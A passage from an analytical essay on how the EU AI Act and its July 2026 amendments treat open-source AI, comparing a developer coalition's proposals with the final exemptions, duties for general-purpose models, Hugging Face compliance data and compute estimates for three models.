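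The threshold suited the start-ups. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that only OpenAI's GPT-4 exceeded it, and quoted Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, calling the finished Act "perfectly manageable for us". Castro (2024), in *The EU's AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open-Source AI*, recalled that the treatment of open source remained in dispute until the final hours. He wrote that the issue caused concern because many of Europe's more successful AI start-ups had released open models. His explanation does not involve the volunteers and researchers for whom the coalition had mainly argued.

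### An adviser's recollection

The start-ups' campaign cannot explain the origin of Parliament's open-source exemption, which was in a committee text months before Mistral existed. One account comes from Jordan Maris, a former parliamentary assistant who worked on the Act and later joined the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software. In a talk in Brussels in February 2025, he described a young policy adviser who sat in Parliament's negotiations on the Act before ChatGPT and asked, as they were coming to a close, "what about open source?" The adviser was evidently Maris himself, who wrote in a discussion below the Open Source Initiative's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules* that he "was responsible for creating an exemption for Open Source AI".

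The dates in Maris's account are plausible, since the legal affairs committee approved its open-source clause in September 2022, GitHub published its recommendations in October, and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November. But Maris did not name the committee or the meeting, and he was telling it as a funny story more than two years later. GitHub gives itself a larger role, having represented open-source developers in EU discussions since 2021 and sent Parliament recommendations for a tailored exemption. Both accounts could be true, since an adviser may bring up a question that lobbyists have already raised.

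Maris also admits that the drafting was too loose. In *Open Source in EU policy* (2024), slides for an earlier talk, he called the result "an imprecise exemption" that companies had exploited for open-washing, or claiming the label "open source" while withholding what it implies. He recalled that after the law had passed, an adviser to a member of Parliament asked the Open Source Initiative what open-source AI was.

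In April 2025 a group of members of Parliament, including Voss and the other lead negotiator, Brando Benifei, wrote to the Commission about the same problem. Their letter, the Open Source Initiative's *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement* (2025), credits Parliament with adding the exemption to give the open-source community room to experiment. It does not mention the coalition. It is also not fully independent support for Maris, who had said in February that his organisation was helping members prepare a letter to the Commission.

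No negotiator is known to have cited the July paper. Borrowed wording would be hard to detect because the coalition drafted no clauses. The closest thing to evidence of influence is Open Future's remark about the Commission's two tiers in October, but Open Future had signed the paper and claimed only a resemblance.

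## How far does the final Act match the proposals?

The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024 and amended it in July 2026. Neither version includes any of the coalition's five recommendations in full. The EU adopted most of them in part and rejected the request for testing in real-world conditions. The Act's term for foundation models is "general-purpose AI models". Research and testing have separate rows in the table, although the coalition combined them in one recommendation.

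| What the coalition wanted | What the Act provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of "AI component" | A description in Recital 103, but no definition in the articles | Partly met |
| Protection for joint development and public repositories | Exemptions for many open-source systems (Article 2(12)) and for suppliers of open-source components (Article 25(4)), but not for suppliers of general-purpose models | Partly met |
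| An AI Office that hears open-source developers | An AI Office within the Commission (Article 64) and an advisory forum, with no seats reserved for open source | Partly met |
| A broad research exemption | Exemptions for purely scientific systems and models (Article 2(6)) and for work before release (Article 2(8)) | Partly met |
| Limited testing in real-world conditions | No exemption (Article 2(8)) | Refused |
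| Tiered duties for foundation models | Two tiers divided by systemic risk, and a further exemption for open models (Articles 51, 53 and 55) | Partly met |

### Research, testing and publication

Article 2(6), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service, but its last sentence, in activeMind.legal's copy, is "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." Parliament had adopted this limit in its June 2023 position, and the coalition had asked negotiators to soften it.

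The refusal matters most for high-risk systems. Anyone testing a hiring tool on real applicants must follow the Act's procedure, which includes writing a testing plan. A public demonstration of an ordinary chatbot also loses the research exemption, but the Act requires little of such a system beyond telling people they are talking to a machine. Most of the demonstrations on Hugging Face are therefore less affected than the coalition feared.

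Publishing a model may be a bigger problem than testing it. Wernick and Meding (2026), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, argue that researchers can lose their exemption by posting their models and code, as major AI conferences encourage. The exemption in Article 2(6) covers putting a model into service but not placing it on the market, and the one in Article 2(8) stops applying at release. A free download can count as placing a model on the market. On this reading, a university team could become a regulated provider by uploading a model it developed under an exemption.

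The argument depends on whether the upload is part of a "commercial activity". EU guidance on product law leaves that to case-by-case assessment and excludes occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists. Wernick and Meding favour a broad reading that includes professional activity, because many high-risk uses are in public services and a narrow reading would exempt public bodies. That is a good reason to cover a ministry that supplies a system for screening benefit claims, but a weaker one to cover an academic who posts a language model.

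The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also suggest leniency. The Commission raised its proposed size threshold for general-purpose models because several of the smaller models it had used as examples came from academic groups and research non-profits, and it considered them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide on Hugging Face's community blog, likewise lists full or partial exemptions for research models.

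Wernick and Meding think regulators are unlikely to prioritise enforcement against research organisations. They expect the harm to come from cautious principal investigators and legal departments that withhold models. A team could label its model "for research only", but according to their account of the Commission's guidelines, a general-purpose model with that restriction no longer counts as open source. The team might then lose the open-source exemption while trying to secure the research exemption.

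### Components, repositories and the AI Office

Recital 103 counts software, data and models, including general-purpose models, as AI components. That addresses part of the coalition's complaint, though only in a recital. The same recital weakens the assurance about repositories that the coalition had wanted to strengthen. Parliament's Recital 12b had stated that posting a component on an open repository was not placing it on the market. Recital 103 says only that posting is not, in itself, a way of making money from the component, and Recital 97 lists direct download among the ways to place a general-purpose model on the market.

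Article 2(12) exempts open-source systems unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to transparency duties. The law firm Orrick calls the exception "surprisingly limited" in *The EU AI Act* (2024), but the coalition had already accepted these limits in Parliament's draft.

The coalition did less well on supply chains. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a part of it must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of open-source tools and components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. Recital 89, as reproduced by DATUREX, also excludes general-purpose models from the exemption, although Parliament's earlier version, Recital 12c, did not. A volunteer group might therefore have to help a medical device company that had downloaded its general-purpose model, unless a court decides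 that posting a model does not count as supplying it to those who download it.

The July 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), made breaches of this paragraph punishable by fines. Wernick and Meding put the maximum for this category of fine at €15 million. The duty will not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

The amended wording, in the European Commission's *Article 25*, also brings back the confusion over components. It lists AI models and components as separate things a supplier might provide, but then exempts open-source components "other than general-purpose AI models", an exception that makes sense only if models are components. The developer of a small, specialised open model therefore cannot be sure whether the exemption applies. The coalition had requested a definition in the articles, which would have prevented this.

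The amendments did not change Articles 2(6), 2(8), 2(12), 51, 53, 54 or 55, but they added two bans that have applied since 2 December 2026. The bans cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider can break the law without intending such output if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Open-source systems are not exempt, although under a recital, which corrections are reasonable after release depends partly on how the developer released the system. Because the bans apply to systems, a packaged image generator is clearly at risk, but a bare file of parameters probably is not.

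Parliament had wanted an independent AI Office, but it is part of the Commission. The 2026 amendments require the EU to give the office adequate resources. The advisory forum's membership is much the same as in Parliament's draft, with no seats reserved for open-source developers.

### Two departures on models

The coalition's plan would have applied the further duties to any model supplied commercially. The Act reserves its upper tier for models with "systemic risk", meaning risk specific to the most capable models and large enough to affect the whole EU market. It presumes this risk when training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. The Commission can also designate other models and change the threshold. Developers in this tier must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against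 cyberattacks, while a start-up that sells a small closed model has none of these duties.

The other departure concerns the lower tier. The coalition's baseline included reducing foreseeable risks, checking training data and writing documentation. The Act has no general duty to reduce risks or check data for models below the systemic tier. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, their developers must do four things:

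- keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, for the authorities;
- give information to companies that build on the model;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content.

Article 53(2) then excuses developers of open models from the duties to produce documentation and to provide information to other companies. BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* adds that, under Article 54(6), open developers outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. The European Commission's *Recital 104* explains that the copyright and training-data duties remain because an open licence does not necessarily reveal what data the developer used or how the developer complied with copyright law. Open developers therefore have to provide less documentation than the coalition had offered, but they have to do more on copyright. The coalition's baseline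 included a summary of copyrighted data but no compliance policy.

Two signatories reacted quite differently within days of the December 2023 deal. In Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023), Paul Keller wrote that the tiers closely resembled the joint proposal and would, on their own, have left enough room for open developers. He objected to the extra exemption because it would let open models be less transparent than proprietary ones, creating "a strong incentive" to adopt open licences while violating their spirit. He wanted negotiators to limit the open-source exemption to systems and use the tiers for models.

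In *On Openness & Copyright, EU AI Act Final Version*, Creative Commons welcomed the same exemption as "further breathing room" but objected to the computing threshold, which it called arbitrary and only loosely related to a model's real impact. It was pleased that developers could summarise their sources of training data instead of listing every copyrighted work, but worried that EU copyright rules would apply to models brought into the EU even if developers had trained them elsewhere.

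Open Future's objection is sound but applies to fewer companies than it suggests. To qualify for the exemption, a company must publish its model's parameters and let others modify and redistribute them, which is a lot to give up to avoid some paperwork. The exemption is more tempting to a company that would give its model away anyway. Such a company can stop documenting its training process and test results for regulators, and the conditions for the exemption don't require it to publish that information.

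### What counts as open source

The Act requires a licence that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute the model. The developer must also publish the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use. Keller noted that these conditions go well beyond what open-source licences normally require. Developers do not have to publish the training data or code, although the coalition had argued that outsiders may need both to understand a system. EleutherAI, which publishes its data and code, gets the same relief as a company that releases only parameters and a short description.

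Critics disagree about whether the law's idea of open source is too loose or too strict. The French consultancy inno3 argues in *Open Source and AI* that the wording reveals a narrow interpretation of the term. Creative Commons observed that the definition was still in dispute.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines settle some of these questions in practice. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* reports that a developer who makes money from a model loses the exemption. Recital 103 counts paid technical support as making money from the model. The coalition had also treated paid support as commercial supply, but under its plan a developer who charged for support would have had to meet every duty in Article 28b. Under the Act, the developer of a small model who does so mainly has to write the documentation.

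Wernick and Meding report that the Commission's guidelines allow licences to set reasonable, safety-oriented limits on uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Developers can demonstrate compliance by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures on transparency, copyright and safety. Those who do not follow it must show the Commission another adequate method of compliance. Meta, which releases the downloadable Llama models, declined to sign the Code, as PPC Land reported in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Most of the Code is of little use to developers of open models below the systemic tier, because the Act requires only the copyright policy and the training summary from them.

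### Enforcement and the response on Hugging Face

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine developers. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, looked for signs of a reaction on Hugging Face. They collected the public models, datasets and demonstrations created up to 2 September 2026, and searched about 4.2 million descriptive pages (known as cards), more than a million discussions and over 70 million records of changes. Two people independently sorted every match into categories and agreed on 96% of them.

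The search found 1,394 cards that mentioned the Act, or 0.033% of the total, as well as 41 discussions and 132 records of changes. Of the cards, 1,012 were for models. In 955 of these, the owner claimed to comply or assigned responsibility to somebody else, often in a sentence or two. Only nine cards of any kind included a claim that the Act did not apply. In one of them, the owner mistook the Commission's guideline on computing power for a rule in the Act. Users alleged violations in 15 discussions, but one user started ten of those, and others reported that user for spam in three cases.

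Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that some publishers rely on the open-source exemption without meeting its conditions. A model without an open licence does not qualify for the exemption, and earlier research found that only 37.8% of models on the site declared a licence in machine-readable form.

The study measures how often people mention the law, which is a poor guide to how often they obey it, since a developer can publish a training summary without naming the Act. Most of the three million models on the site probably have no duties under Article 53, because they are small, specialised or only lightly adapted from other models. According to CADE, a developer who modifies someone else's general-purpose model may become a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Few hobbyists use nearly that much. A study of the much smaller number of large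 models would reveal more about compliance.

The law has affected the supply of some open models. In one discussion, the owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 explained that they had retired both, partly to prepare for the Act's requirements in 2026.

### Three models under the current rules

The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language or produce images or video from text. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words), because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The table applies this estimate to two of the coalition's examples and to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model with downloadable parameters, as if all three had been released today.

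| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Likely duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B (EleutherAI) | 20.6 billion | 472 billion | 5.8 × 10^22 | None under Article 53 |
| BLOOM (BigScience) | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10^23 | Copyright policy and training summary, and perhaps documentation |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | All duties in both tiers |

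GPT-NeoX-20B falls below the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models, and would exceed it only if its true training compute were more than 70% higher than estimated. The Commission could still treat it as general-purpose if it were exceptionally versatile for its size, but that is hard to argue for a model of its generation. The concern that EleutherAI might have to register every saved version of its models also no longer applies, because the final Act does not require developers to register ordinary general-purpose models and the Commission treats all stages of a model's development as one model.

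BLOOM is above the threshold, and Wernick and Meding name it as a possible general-purpose model, but its licence makes it uncertain whether the open-source exemption applies. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues read the exemption as requiring use without restrictions, which would disqualify BLOOM. The Commission is more lenient and allows safety-oriented limits. The licence's bans on giving medical advice and predicting crimes fit this allowance fairly well, but its ban on passing off generated text as human writing is harder to justify as a response to a significant risk. If the licence did not qualify, BigScience would have to supply the documentation that the exemption waives, which would be manageable because the project had already published so much about its model.

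The licence makes no difference for Llama 3.1 405B, because no open-source exemption from the model duties applies in the systemic tier. Meta would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model would cross the threshold, which could be before training began. Meta could argue that the model no longer matches the most advanced ones, and the Commission accepts that this standard rises over time. Since the model was first released in 2024, Meta would have a reasonable case today. But it would have to prove that case, and the duties would apply while the Commission decided.

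Meta could not escape the tier by pointing to safeguards, because the Commission does not accept them as grounds for an exemption. Meta would also have to keep reducing risks throughout the model's life, which is difficult once other people have copies that it cannot change or withdraw.
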